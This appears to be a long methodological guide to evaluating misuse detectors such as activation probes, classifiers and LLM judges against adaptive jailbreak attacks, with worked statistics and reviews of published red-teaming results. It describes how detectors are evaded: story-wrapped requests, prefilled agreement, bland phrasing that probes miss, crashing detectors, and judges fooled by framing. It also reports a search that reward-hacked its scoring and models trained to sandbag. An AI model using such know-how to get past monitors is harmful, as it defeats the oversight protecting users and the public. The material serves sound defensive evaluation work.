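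*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law and models the differences between prompts with another distribution. The disagreement matters most when someone fits a curve to a hundred tries and extrapolates to a thousand, because the result then depends on an assumption about prompts that have hardly ever succeeded. It is safer to run the thousand tries, or to report results only up to the number of tries made.

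A search that learns from its failures can do better than any of these curves, because p rises as the search goes on. The evaluator has to check whether a particular search does learn.

### Searches that only see the verdict

In Blandfort and Graham's search, GPT-5 learned from only brief feedback to write conversations that a probe for high-stakes conversations usually missed. The probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on test data unlike its training data, so an ordinary evaluation would have shown little sign of this weakness.

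Blandfort and Graham also asked each attacking model to summarise what had worked, then checked many of the patterns against the conversations. The probe tended to miss serious matters described in a bland, procedural tone. In one example, a user asks for a neutral note telling a hospital ward to stop programming its pain-relief pumps because the orders don't match the devices. An error could injure a patient, but the note reads like office administration. The probe also missed conversations that only hinted at something serious.

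The probe also raised false alarms. It flagged an economics class exercise, clearly labelled as fictional, in which a central bank responds to a funding crisis. In another test, a probe on a smaller model flagged an emergency-room patient's question to a chatbot about the wi-fi.

Together these errors suggest that the probes react partly to vocabulary and tone, not only to what is at stake. A developer can test this by describing a serious situation in both dramatic and bland language, then doing the same for a trivial one. There is good reason to read the successful attacks as well as count them, because the failure rate alone wouldn't have suggested this test.

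Results varied widely between runs. With Gemma-3-27B as the attacker, the probe missed 78% of high-stakes conversations in one run and none in two others. Blandfort and Graham noticed that the attacking models usually settled on a strategy within the first three rounds and kept it, so a poor first idea could ruin a whole run.

**Kramár and colleagues found that their iterative search was worse than starting again.** For 100 harmful cyber requests, they had an attacking model write a disguised version of each, told it whether the disguise had got past the detector and whether the answer was harmful, and let it revise the disguise for up to ten turns. They did this 20 times per request. They then asked how well ten independent first attempts would have done. If 3 of the 20 first attempts at a request succeeded, for instance, ten fresh starts would succeed with a chance of

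1 − (17/20)¹⁰ ≈ 80%

Across all 100 requests combined, fresh starts beat the iterative search at every number of turns above one. Letting the attacker see successes and failures from other runs made the search only negligibly better than fresh starts.

Fresh starts did better even though this comparison, if anything, favors the iterative search. The formula underestimates the success rate of fresh starts on average, because a request with a 2% chance of success per attempt will usually show no successes in 20 attempts, and the formula then estimates its chance of success as zero.

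The most likely explanation is that the attacker learned little from each turn and stayed too close to its first idea, as many of Blandfort and Graham's attackers did. A fresh start at least brings a new idea. The result shows only that this search learned little from its feedback, not that the detector is hard to search against.

GPT-5 may have learned more in the other study because its task was easier. It could choose any high-stakes subject, so it could reuse a successful pattern on a new topic, and it didn't have to get an answer out of a model. Kramár and colleagues fixed the request and required a harmful answer. Anyone who reports an iterative attack should include the fresh-start comparison, which needs no extra queries. Without it, readers can't tell whether ten turns of adaptation worked better than ten independent attempts.

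Kramár and colleagues therefore stopped iterating and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request once, as part of a story. They also ran an automated search for better rewriting instructions, but early runs exploited a flaw in the scoring. After the researchers fixed the flaw, the search raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

They call the resulting test set "adaptive red teaming". But nobody revised the individual rewrites in response to the probe under test, so for any new probe this is close to a fixed attack set. The new set was still far harder than the older one. These are the shares of attacks that two detectors missed.

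| Detector | Older jailbreaks | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The probe looks better than Gemini on the older jailbreaks but misses twice as many of the rewritten requests. Part of the increase in misses may come from how the sets were made. Kramár and colleagues checked that the rewrites drew harmful answers, whereas they applied the older jailbreaks to every request. This difference can't explain why the probe went from better than Gemini to worse. A plausible reason is that Gemini can follow a story and find the request in it, while the probe had learned from plainer requests.

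One rewrite got 42.5% of these requests past the probe, so a search that learned from feedback would presumably get more past it.

### Transfer between detectors

An attack transfers if it was developed against one detector and also evades another. Transfer matters to attackers who can't query the real detector but can practise on a similar one. It matters to operators as well, because a second detector adds little if the same attacks get past both.

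*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* gives a clear case of weak transfer in its test of a prompt-injection probe. An attacker with full access searched for text that lowered the probe's score while the model kept following the injection. The paper also tested the finished attack on a separate text classifier from Protect AI, which the search had not used. This is the recall of each detector at a 5% false positive rate.

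| Detector | Plain injections | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 1.000 | 0.475 |
| Text classifier | 0.625 | 0.600 |

The classifier missed 40% of the optimised attacks, but it had already missed 37.5% of the plain ones, so transfer accounts for at most 2.5 percentage points. An evaluator who reported only the 40% would greatly overstate the effect of transfer. All four figures are consistent with a test of 40 prompts, in which case the classifier missed one more optimised attack than plain attacks.

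Attacks transfer better between detectors that resemble each other, as Aremu and colleagues found with two separately trained probes. Small differences in design can still matter. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, an attack that completely defeated a mean-pooled probe hardly changed the score under a different pooling rule. Bailey and colleagues also found that attacks on one kind of detector fooled another kind, but not the reverse, so an evaluator has to test each direction separately.

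An operator might consider running the probe and the text classifier together. If their misses were independent, the optimised attack would get past both with a probability of 0.525 × 0.400, or 21%. That would be an improvement on 52.5%, but the pair would also raise nearly twice as many false alarms.

But an attacker who knows about the second detector will search against both. Jahed and Alouani's single attack evaded five probes at once, without needing a search on one probe to transfer to the others. Those probes were all of the same kind, so the result doesn't show that a probe and a text classifier would be as easy to evade together, and the weak transfer between detectors doesn't show that they would be harder. Finding out requires running the search against the whole system and counting an attack as successful only if it evades every detector.

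### When the search finds nothing

A search can fail because the detector is strong, because the search is poor, or because the rules of the test restrict the search too tightly. The last two are common. One attack in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) used gradients to try to lower a detector's score on 20 harmful prompts. After 100 steps, the mean score had fallen from 3.681 to 3.675, still well above the threshold of zero, and the detector still caught every prompt.

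We can learn very little about the detector from this failure. The attack could make only tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt, which the paper gives as a reason it failed. The search also didn't have to keep the request harmful. Without that requirement, any search free to change the text could have reached a low score by writing something innocent.

Before trusting a failed search, testers can quickly check it by running it again without the task condition. The search should soon find harmless text that scores low. If it can't, it is broken or too restricted, and its failure is not evidence that the detector is robust.

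Two more checks are nearly as easy. First, the search should get the model to do the harmful task when the detector is switched off. If it doesn't, the model's own refusals may have stopped the attack. Second, the search should succeed against a detector already known to be weak. One experiment in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* would have failed the first check, because text optimised to make a model follow injections lowered compliance from 28% to 10%. The paper sensibly does not treat this as evidence that the model resists stronger attacks.

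Jahed and Alouani's work comes closer to an informative failure. They retrained their probes on examples of the attack, then attacked the new probes directly from several starting points. They report that it was very difficult to find an attack that worked. The same search had usually broken the original probes within 120 rounds, so this is evidence that the retrained probes resist it. Without a success rate or a number of attempts, it is hard to say how much.

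It is weaker evidence about other searches. Jahed and Alouani's attacks all added optimised text in the same place. Kanwat's retrained classifier also resisted the kinds of attack it had trained on, and the search that beat it usually worked by changing something those attacks all had in common. A search restricted to attacks of the same form would probably have found much less.

Random rewording can also miss variants that evade the detector if they are rare. Suppose that the scores of working variants follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is 0.5. The lowest of 20 such scores averages about 1.1, the lowest of 100 about 0.5, and the lowest of 1,000 about −0.2, so an attacker needs about a hundred rewordings to get past this detector. If the mean were 5 instead, only about one variant in 300,000 would go unflagged, and a thousand attempts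 would probably all fail.

A search that builds on its best variant isn't limited in this way, because each round starts from a lower score than the one before. The detector with a mean of 5 could look almost perfect against random rewording but fall quickly to a search that makes steady progress. Plotting the lowest working score against the number of tries helps to show whether the search ran long enough. If the score was still falling when the budget ran out, the search stopped too early. If it levelled off well above the threshold in several independent runs, and the search passed the checks above, the detector has withstood a serious attempt by that kind of attacker.

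## Checking that the measurement is sound

Some results from the position grid and the search may not reflect how well the detector works. If no attack succeeded, the detector may have stopped them all, or the attacks might have failed even without it. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations with a handful of checks, most of which need only a few extra runs.

### A withdrawn table of results

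Mitra's paper, which supplied the names for the three kinds of adaptive attack, is a good case to practise on because it reports several of these checks next to the results they undermine. In November 2026 Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, and pointed readers to a list of known issues in the code repository. The numbers below therefore only illustrate how to read such a table and are not evidence about the probe. The table would mislead a careless reader even if the code had been correct.

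When the probe fires on the first five tokens of an answer, the system stops the answer and replaces it with a refusal. Mitra designed the system to stop prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, usually an eager agreement, and the model continues from there. The paper tested the plain attack and four adaptive ones. In the last, the attacker writes a harmless opening of more than five tokens, so the probe reads only that opening.

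| Attack | Attempts per model | Mistral: halted | Mistral: succeeded | Llama: halted | Llama: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted prefilling | 20 | 0% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Delayed payload | 75 | 0% | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Window evasion | 50 | 4% | 26% | 100% | 0% |
| Probe-aware search | 20 | 0% | 40% | 65% | 30% |
| Prefilling past the window | 40 | 0% | 53% | 100% | 0% |

The table does not support the claim that adaptive attacks defeat the probe on Mistral, or the claim that on Llama the probe withstands all of them except the search.

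### The attack has to work without the detector

The zeros in the last column follow from the 100% beside them. If the probe halts every answer and the system replaces each one with a refusal, no attack can succeed. The table doesn't show how Llama would have answered with the probe off, because the probe was on throughout the run. The delayed payloads might have failed even without it, since Llama refused all 40 harmful requests in a related test with differently worded openings and no defence.

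Let h be the share of attempts that complete the harmful task when the detector is off, and r the share of those working attempts that the detector flags. Then

attack success rate = h · (1 − r)

A success rate of 4% could mean that 80% of attempts would work without the detector and it stops 95% of those, or that only 4% would work and it stops none of them.

The simplest way to get both numbers is to let the detector score each attempt without acting on it. The model then finishes its answer, and the evaluator records whether the answer was harmful and whether the detector would have flagged it. Running each attack twice, once with the detector and once without, is less reliable because many models give a different answer each time. Recording the score also lets the evaluator calculate the result at any threshold later. During an adaptive attack, the test system can still tell the attacker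 that an attempt was blocked whenever the detector would have flagged it, and keep the full answer for the evaluator.

Mitra recommends reporting r directly, as the detection rate among attempts that produced harm. On two of the seven models in the paper, one set of new attacks produced no harm, and Mitra left the rate undefined. That is the right choice, because a rate of 0% or 100% would have looked like a finding about the probe when the attacks had simply failed.

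*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* warns, based on its own results, about attacks that work on one prompt but not on another. Its "attacks" are models that the researchers trained to fail maths questions whenever the prompt mentions an audit. Three of the study's detectors scored eight of these models. Two detectors flagged none of them, so they appeared to have missed all eight. The third, an activation probe, appeared to have caught all eight because it gave them very high scores.

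The researchers then checked whether the models were hiding anything under the prompt that the detectors had used, and found that they weren't. Mentioning the audit changed accuracy by between −10 and +4.5 percentage points. Under the prompt from the original check, it lowered the same models' accuracy by 40 to 84.5 points. The two prompts differed only in an instruction to work step by step and to format the answer in a certain way. Since the models weren't hiding any ability under the detectors' prompt, the scores didn't measure how well the detectors find hidden ability.

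A jailbreak that works in a bare chat window could fail during the detector test if the test uses a long system prompt or a shorter limit on the answer. The evaluator has to check that the jailbreak works with the same model version, system prompt and settings as the test.

### The detector has to catch the unadapted attack

On Mistral, the probe halted none of the 20 unadapted attacks. An adaptive test measures how much worse a detector does once the attacker adapts, and this probe could not do worse. The Mistral columns therefore do not measure the effect of adaptation.

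The adaptive attacks succeeded only 26% to 53% of the time, compared with 80% for the plain attack, so an attacker facing this probe would have done better not to adapt. The probe can explain very little of this drop, because it halted just 2 of the 185 adaptive attempts. Most likely, adapting the attacks made them less effective.

The zero is also suspicious, because the paper's main results have a probe on the same model halting 82% of prefilling attacks. An appendix suggests a reason. When Mitra reloaded the saved probe under newer versions of the software libraries, the share it halted fell from 82% to 12%, and training a new probe brought it back to 80%. The test of prefilling past the window had used the old saved probe. With a new one, the result on Mistral went from halting none of the attacks to halting all of those that produced harm. (The new probe also halted every harmless request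 in that test, so the second result was no more useful than the first.)

A developer can catch this kind of fault in minutes by keeping a small set of attacks that the detector is known to flag and running them through the same code at the same threshold before each test. If the detector misses them, the cause is probably a software change, a wrong file or a wrong setting, and the adaptive test should wait.

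Detectors used for comparison need the same check. Mitra reports that Llama Guard 3, a text classifier from Meta, flagged none of 80 answers on either model, although 70% to 100% of them contained harmful content. The classifier may be that bad at this task, but when a widely used product flags nothing at all, the test code may also be feeding it the wrong text or misreading its output. Testing it on a few plainly harmful examples would settle the matter. The paper's results also conflict. Half of the answers came from AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak, but another table shows that AutoDAN succeeded against undefended Llama only once in 40 attempts. If that table is right, almost all of the AutoDAN answers from Llama were harmless, and the classifier had little to flag among them.

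The probe on Llama passes this check, since it halted 16 of the 20 unadapted attacks. It halted 13 of 20 after the probe-aware search. These are the only two results in the table that could be used to measure the effect of adapting, and a difference of three attempts is too small to support much of a conclusion.

The other three adaptive attacks on Llama look odd for a different reason. The probe halted every attempt, compared with 80% for the plain attack. An attack designed to get past a detector shouldn't be easier to catch than a plain one. When it is, the detector may be reacting to something added to disguise the attack.

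### Matched benign controls

Mitra tested this for prefilling past the window by putting the same harmless openings in front of harmless requests. The probe on Llama halted 100% of those too. A simple way to read such a pair of numbers is to subtract them:

share of attacks flagged − share of matched benign controls flagged

Here the difference is 100% − 100% = 0, so the probe responded to the opening, not the harm. The paper gives no such control for the delayed payloads or the window evasion, where the probe on Llama also halted everything. Those two results could therefore be real detection or the same mistake.

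An ordinary false positive rate wouldn't have revealed the problem. The probe raised no false alarms on 50 everyday harmless prompts, because nobody had written the start of the answer for those. In another experiment, the retrained Mistral probe fired on 79% of attempts that produced harm and 92.5% of harmless requests, both using openings from the probe's training data.

Mitra also ran the control in reverse on Mistral, starting from ten attacks that the probe had missed. Replacing the harmful request with a harmless one, while keeping the same opening, made the probe fire on nine of the ten. The probe had apparently learned to recognise eager agreement in the first five tokens. When a request is harmful, words about its subject tend to replace the agreement in those tokens.

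A control should use the same disguise as the attack but make a harmless request. For example, the control for a request disguised as fiction is a harmless request in the same kind of story, and the control for a request in code words is a harmless request in the same code. The evaluator should write separate controls for each adaptive attack, because each disguise adds something new that the detector might react to.

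A detector that reacts only to form can still be useful. If no legitimate user ever wrote the start of the model's answer, flagging everyone who did would stop these attacks without affecting legitimate users. But some services let developers write the start of the answer, and developers use this for ordinary work. The attacker can also change the form at any time, so the operator shouldn't expect such a detector to catch the same harmful request in a different form.

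**Tests that use models trained to misbehave need benign controls as well.** Researchers often test detectors on models they have deliberately fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to do something bad, which is convenient because they know the right answer. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, a probe was trained to tell a model fine-tuned to hide its ability from the original model, and it separated the two perfectly (AUROC 1.000). The researchers then made two harmless fine-tunes in the same way. The probe flagged 99.0% of the examples from one and 99.5% from the other, which showed that it had learned to detect fine-tuning.

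*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations so strongly that the difference is visible in the first few tokens of random text. Almost any probe that compares a fine-tuned model with the original can detect this change, whatever the fine-tuning was for.

One remedy is to train the probe with a harmless fine-tune as the control instead of the original model, so that both sides carry traces of fine-tuning. In the sandbagging study, this worked on one pair of models, with at most 1.5% false positives, but mostly failed on new ones. The researchers had decided in advance that the probe should reach an AUROC of at least 0.9, with no more than 10% false positives, on at least four of five training runs it had not seen. It met this standard on one run, and on two after they added two more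 kinds of harmless fine-tune to its training data. A probe can apparently learn the peculiarities of a single control just as it learned those of fine-tuning, so an evaluator needs several controls from separate training runs and has to keep some of them out of the probe's training data.

### What the judge reads

Every figure for attack success depends on a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer is harmful. If the judge sees only what the detector sees, the two can agree because both are missing the same information.

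In one of Mitra's experiments, both the probe and the judge read the first five tokens of the answer. After prefilling, those tokens are usually the agreement that the attack inserted. The judge labeled this agreement as harmful and the probe had learned to fire on it, so the probe seemed to detect harm very well. Neither had read any harmful content, because five tokens are too few to contain much.

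Mitra then let the judge read 30 tokens and kept the probe at five. Detection fell on five of the six models where the comparison was possible. It fell from 62.5% to 14.3% on Qwen-2.5 and from 87.5% to 50% on Gemma-2, but rose from 75% to 100% on Llama. The paper had originally reported 50% detection on a seventh model, Gemma-4-31B, but the judge with 30 tokens found no harm in any of the 50 test answers, so the probe had nothing to detect.

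The short judge had also labelled the data that trained the probes. A probe trained on those labels learns to predict the judge's mistakes, and a test scored by the same judge counts those predictions as correct. When Mitra used the longer judge throughout and reselected the best layer for each model, detection matched or beat the original figure on four of the six models. Some of the drop in detection had therefore come from tuning the probes to the short judge's labels.

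Thirty tokens is only about twenty words, and dangerous instructions can open with more harmless text than that. The judge should read everything the user would have received, as well as the request, since an answer about "food flavorings" looks innocent until the reader knows what the words stand for.

The judge should differ from the detector in other ways too. If they are both language models trained on similar data, they may both classify a harmful answer as harmless because it sounds bland and official. The detector then lets the answer through and the judge records a failed attack, so the test misses an attack it was meant to find.

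### How far to trust an automatic judge

The crudest judges search the answer for set phrases. Mitra used one of these and rescored some of the results with a language model. Rescoring raised the measured success rate from 20% to 70% on Llama for 20 requests reworded to hide their intent, and from 0% to 40% on Mistral for an attack that wraps the request in nested fiction. The phrase judge also produced three false positives, counting strings of gibberish as harmful answers because each began with the agreement that the attacker had supplied.

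A language model used as a judge can be easy to fool, even though it takes the meaning of an answer into account. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automatic judges with the majority vote of human readers on 596 answers, and then tested whether the judges' verdicts could be changed. Adding harmless framing around a harmful answer, without changing the answer, changed the verdict 57% to 100% of the time, depending on the judge. A single sentence of refusal at the start was often enough. A classifier trained specifically for judging changed its verdict at most 6.7% of the time, although an attack with full access to its weights succeeded in 21 of 30 cases.

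An evaluator's judge is likely to do worst on the answers that the detector also missed. An attacker trying to get past an output classifier will deliberately make the answer look innocent, and models often open with a disclaimer and then answer anyway. Both can mislead the judge, even though real attackers have no reason to fool it.

A judge's accuracy in one test is also a weak predictor of its accuracy in another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers produced by different attacks on different models, and found that good performance on ordinary harmful text didn't reliably carry over. How much an attack confused the judges also depended on the model under attack, and individual judges' scores had no consistent relation to human ratings. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on 12 models in which changing only the prompt template changed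 a judge's resistance to manipulation by up to 40 percentage points. An evaluator who changes the judge's prompt halfway through a project therefore can't compare results from before and after the change.

People therefore need to check a sample from each new test. Suppose a judge counts 40 successes in 1,000 attempts. People read all 40 and agree with 30, so the judge's precision is 75%. They also read a random 200 of the 960 supposed failures and find 5 successes, which suggests about 24 in all 960. The best estimate is then 54 successes, or 5.4%, and the judge's recall is 30 out of 54, about 56%. The same correction can be written as

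true rate ≈ judged rate × precision / recall

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends reporting the judge's precision and recall, but correcting the success rate only for precision. In this example, that would give 3%, further from 5.4% than the uncorrected 4%. Correcting for precision alone suits someone who wants to show that an attack works, because it removes false successes. Nasr and colleagues had that aim, so verifying every attack by hand was enough. A developer who wants to show that attacks fail needs people to read the failures too, to find successes the judge missed.

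Finding successful attacks that were wrongly scored as failures takes more work, because they are scattered among many real failures. Reading the attempts with the longest answers first will probably turn up more of them, since refusals are usually short, but estimating the total requires a random sample.

### Crashes, refusals and searches that cheat

An automated search will exploit any mistake in the scoring code, since it keeps whatever scores well. Kramár and colleagues found such a mistake in their search for rewriting instructions. Early runs sometimes made the rewritten requests so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The scoring code counted the missing answers as successes, even though they contained no harmful information.

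This is called reward hacking, and Kramár and colleagues found that such surprises were common. They fixed this one by counting a missing answer as a failure. They advise starting similar searches with a short run, watching some measures the search isn't trying to improve, and finding out why those lag behind before starting a longer run. For an attack on a detector, good measures to watch are the length of the attack, the share of empty answers, and how harmful people find a few of the winning answers.

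A search also makes rare judging errors more likely to affect the result. Suppose a judge wrongly calls 2% of harmless answers harmful. An evaluator who tests one attack can probably tolerate that. But if a search tries 100 variants that all get harmless answers, and the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that the judge counts at least one variant as a success. The search then keeps that variant and builds on it.

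Luck has a similar effect even when the judge is perfect. If 100 sets of instructions each succeed 20% of the time, and each is tested on 20 requests, the best set will typically seem to succeed about 45% of the time. Kramár and colleagues suspected this kind of luck in another search, for better probes, and reduced it by scoring each candidate several times. An evaluator should always test the best set again on new requests and report only the second result.

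Deciding before the test how to count each possible outcome prevents many of these mistakes.

| What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The detector flagged the attempt before the user received anything harmful | Stopped by the detector, if the attack works with the detector off |
| No flag, and the user received a usable harmful answer | Success |
| No flag, and the model refused | Failure, but not credited to the detector |
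| No flag, and the answer was gibberish or about something else | Failure, but not credited to the detector |
| The model crashed or returned nothing | Failure, with a separate count |
| The detector crashed or gave no verdict | Depends on what the live system does next |

Refusals and gibberish have separate rows because an attack that often ends in either may need only a little more work to succeed. If a disguise always gets past the detector but garbles the answer, a better model might give a clear answer to the same disguised request. Counting these attempts with the ones the detector stopped would hide that risk.

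The last row can hide a weakness. A very long request might crash the detector while the model still answers. If the system releases text when the detector fails, the attacker gets the answer without a flag, which is a successful attack and probably an easy one to repeat. If the system blocks the text, the attack fails, but anyone who can trigger the crash may be able to interrupt the service for other users. Test code often handles such errors differently from the live system, by skipping or retrying the attempt, so the evaluator should deliberately cause a few detector failures in the live system and check what the user receives.

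## Stating the result: budgets, counts and confidence intervals

After these checks, the evaluator has a log of attempts, each marked as a success or a failure. But a reader wants to know, for example, how likely a person with a week to spare is to get a dangerous answer. Estimating this from the log takes some arithmetic and one decision, which the evaluator has to make before the first attack.

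### Setting the threshold in advance

An evaluator who chooses the detector's threshold after seeing the attacks can pick a value that happens to catch them, and new attacks will then succeed more often than the report suggests. It is safer to set the threshold on one sample of benign traffic, measure the false positive rate on a second sample, and only then let the attackers start.

Both samples have to be large if the target rate is low. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 conversations contains about ten false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 conversations, the range narrows to between 0.08% and 0.12%.

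Even a sample of real conversations may not match the traffic a detector sees in use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set their first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the pair of input and output classifiers refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Because these rates differed almost twofold despite the same calibration, a report should give both the rate on the calibration data and the rate in use.

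Attack data can leak into a detector's settings in less obvious ways. When the same researchers combined a probe with a text classifier, they chose the weights that minimised the attack success rate on the test set. This probably did little harm, since equal weights worked nearly as well, but choosing them on a separate set of attacks would have removed the doubt.

If the developer changes the threshold halfway through the test, the evaluator can rescore the recorded attempts only for non-adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker stops once an attempt scores below the old threshold. A slightly stricter threshold will appear to catch many of those attempts, but the attacker would have kept trying if it had been in place.

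### Success at each budget

To report success as a function of budget, the evaluator records how many queries the attacker needed to first succeed at each harmful task, then counts the tasks completed within each budget. These invented results are for 40 tasks, with up to 10,000 queries on each.

| Queries per task | Tasks completed by any attack | 95% interval | Tasks completed by the best single attack |
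|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 of 40 | 0% to 9% | 0 |
| 100 | 2 of 40 | 1% to 17% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 of 40 | 9% to 32% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 15 of 40 | 24% to 53% | 6 |

Someone who wants one answer cares about the 15 tasks that at least one attack could complete. Someone with a long project needs dozens of answers, and would much rather have one attack that works on nearly all of them than search for a new one each time. The best attack here completes only 6 of the 40 tasks, so none is close to universal. Reporting only the 15 would make the detector look weak against the long project, and reporting only "no universal jailbreak" would hide the fact that 15 tasks can be completed.

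When the log holds several independent attempts at a task, the evaluator can work out success at smaller budgets without any new queries. If c of n attempts succeeded, the chance that k of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 3 successes in 20 attempts and a budget of 10, this gives 89%. The simpler formula that Kramár and colleagues used for fresh starts gives 80%. Neither formula suits a search that learns, where the order of the attempts matters.

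OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports some of its results by budget. In its test with multi-turn attackers, the model passes at a budget of n only if it withstands all n attempts. The card also gives results from the security company Gray Swan for 1,810 planted instructions. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally hard, those figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, so the choice of budget changes the headline by a factor of more than ten. (The multi-turn test ran without OpenAI's production classifiers, so it measures the model's own refusals and not a detector, but the same format would suit a detector.)

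### Intervals, and what zero successes can show

The usual textbook interval for a rate shrinks to nothing when the rate is zero, which would make 0 successes in 5 attempts look like certainty. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a measured rate p in n attempts, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With no successes, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to

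3.84 / (n + 3.84)

| Result | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 28% |
| 0 of 40 | 8.8% |
| 0 of 200 | 1.9% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.4% |

The upper end falls to 1% after about 380 attempts without a success. Some reports instead use the "rule of three", which puts the limit at 3/n, or 7.5% for 0 successes in 40 attempts. This limit is a little lower because it is one-sided. Either method is fine if the report names the one used.

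The formula also works for recall. Gao's probe caught none of 38 attacks at its threshold, so its true recall could be as high as 9%. When an attack succeeds every time, the formula gives a lower limit on its success rate. If a jailbroken model answers all eight test questions, the jailbreak's true success rate could be as low as 68%, so eight questions are too few to show that it works on nearly everything in a domain.

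**All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, and they rarely are.** Suppose 200 failed attempts consist of 10 ideas, each reworded 20 times. If one wording of an idea fails, the others probably will too. A rough correction replaces n with

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of attempts per idea and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 200 attempts are worth about 19, and the upper limit rises from 1.9% to 17%.

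Successful attacks can also be near-duplicates. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, correct for this when they estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak against each of several commercial models. With their correction, ten equally strong jailbreaks that share half their techniques with one another count as about two.

A confidence interval also accounts only for random sampling, not for the choice of attacker. Timm and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, built their jailbreaks by combining 67 techniques, most of them from public sources. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in some domain, such as chemical weapons. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal, which gives an interval of 5% to 8%. One experienced tester then picked 500 combinations from the same techniques, and 385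 were universal, or 77%. The interval was correct for random combinations, but it didn't apply to combinations chosen by someone who knows what tends to work.

Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 1,000 random combinations worked, which puts an upper limit of 0.4% on the share of combinations that do. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so several hundred thousand could still work. From the same result, Timm and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak in a given domain would cost at least $14,200. This is best read as a lower limit on the average cost, because even if the average were exactly $14,200, about 39% of attackers who searched at random would succeed for half that or less.

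Their judge probably makes the zeros look better than they are. It missed 23.6% of the successful answers that people found in a sample. If it misses answers at that rate everywhere, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests will score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count.

### Anthropic's red-teaming

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers are among the largest published tests of a detector against people who adapt their attacks, but they still left much uncertain after hundreds of thousands of queries.

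*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first programme, in which Anthropic invited 405 people to get answers to ten dangerous questions and offered up to $15,000 for a report. About 183 of them were active. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Nine reports answered more than six questions to that standard, and no report answered more than five in full detail.

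None of the 183 people found a universal jailbreak, which puts an upper limit of 2.1% on the share of similar people who would find one under similar conditions. This limit is useful to a company that expects a few dozen serious attackers, but less reassuring to one that expects thousands.

The paper reports effort carefully. It estimates 4,720 hours of work from usage logs and surveys, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and claims only "over 3,000" in its headline. The classifiers in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no company could accept. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the paper tested that version on automated attacks. Readers who combine the thousands of hours from the first system with the low refusal rate from the second will credit Anthropic with a detector that the paper didn't test.

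One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because a fault had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer. Excluding it is reasonable for a claim about the classifier. But a real attacker would have kept the answers, so a claim about the whole system should include them.

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported the number of high-risk vulnerabilities in four successive systems. They defined these as attacks that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The paper does not include the intervals below.

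| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

These are Poisson intervals, the usual choice for counting rare events. The upper end is the rate at which so few vulnerabilities would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which so many would. For the production system's single vulnerability, the upper end is the expected count μ that satisfies

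e^(−μ) · (1 + μ) = 0.025

which gives μ = 5.57, and dividing by 198 thousand queries gives 0.028 per thousand.

The production system has the lowest rate, and the paper calls its results the strongest of the four, but its confidence interval overlaps all the others, so the counts alone don't establish that. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the difference directly. The production system received 22% of the queries sent to it and the original pair combined. If the two were equally easy to break, the production system would have about a 15% chance of having at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across both, so the result is weak evidence of an improvement. If the production system kept the same rate over ten times as many queries, the upper limit of its interval would fall to 0.009, just below the pair's lower limit.

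Pooling the results for the three later systems gives somewhat stronger evidence. All three read the answer together with the prompt, and they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries combined. If they were no better than the pair, a split at least this favourable to them would happen about 4% of the time. This supports the general design more than any one version, though I chose the grouping afterwards, and such groupings tend to look a little better than they should.

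The comparison has other problems that no interval covers.

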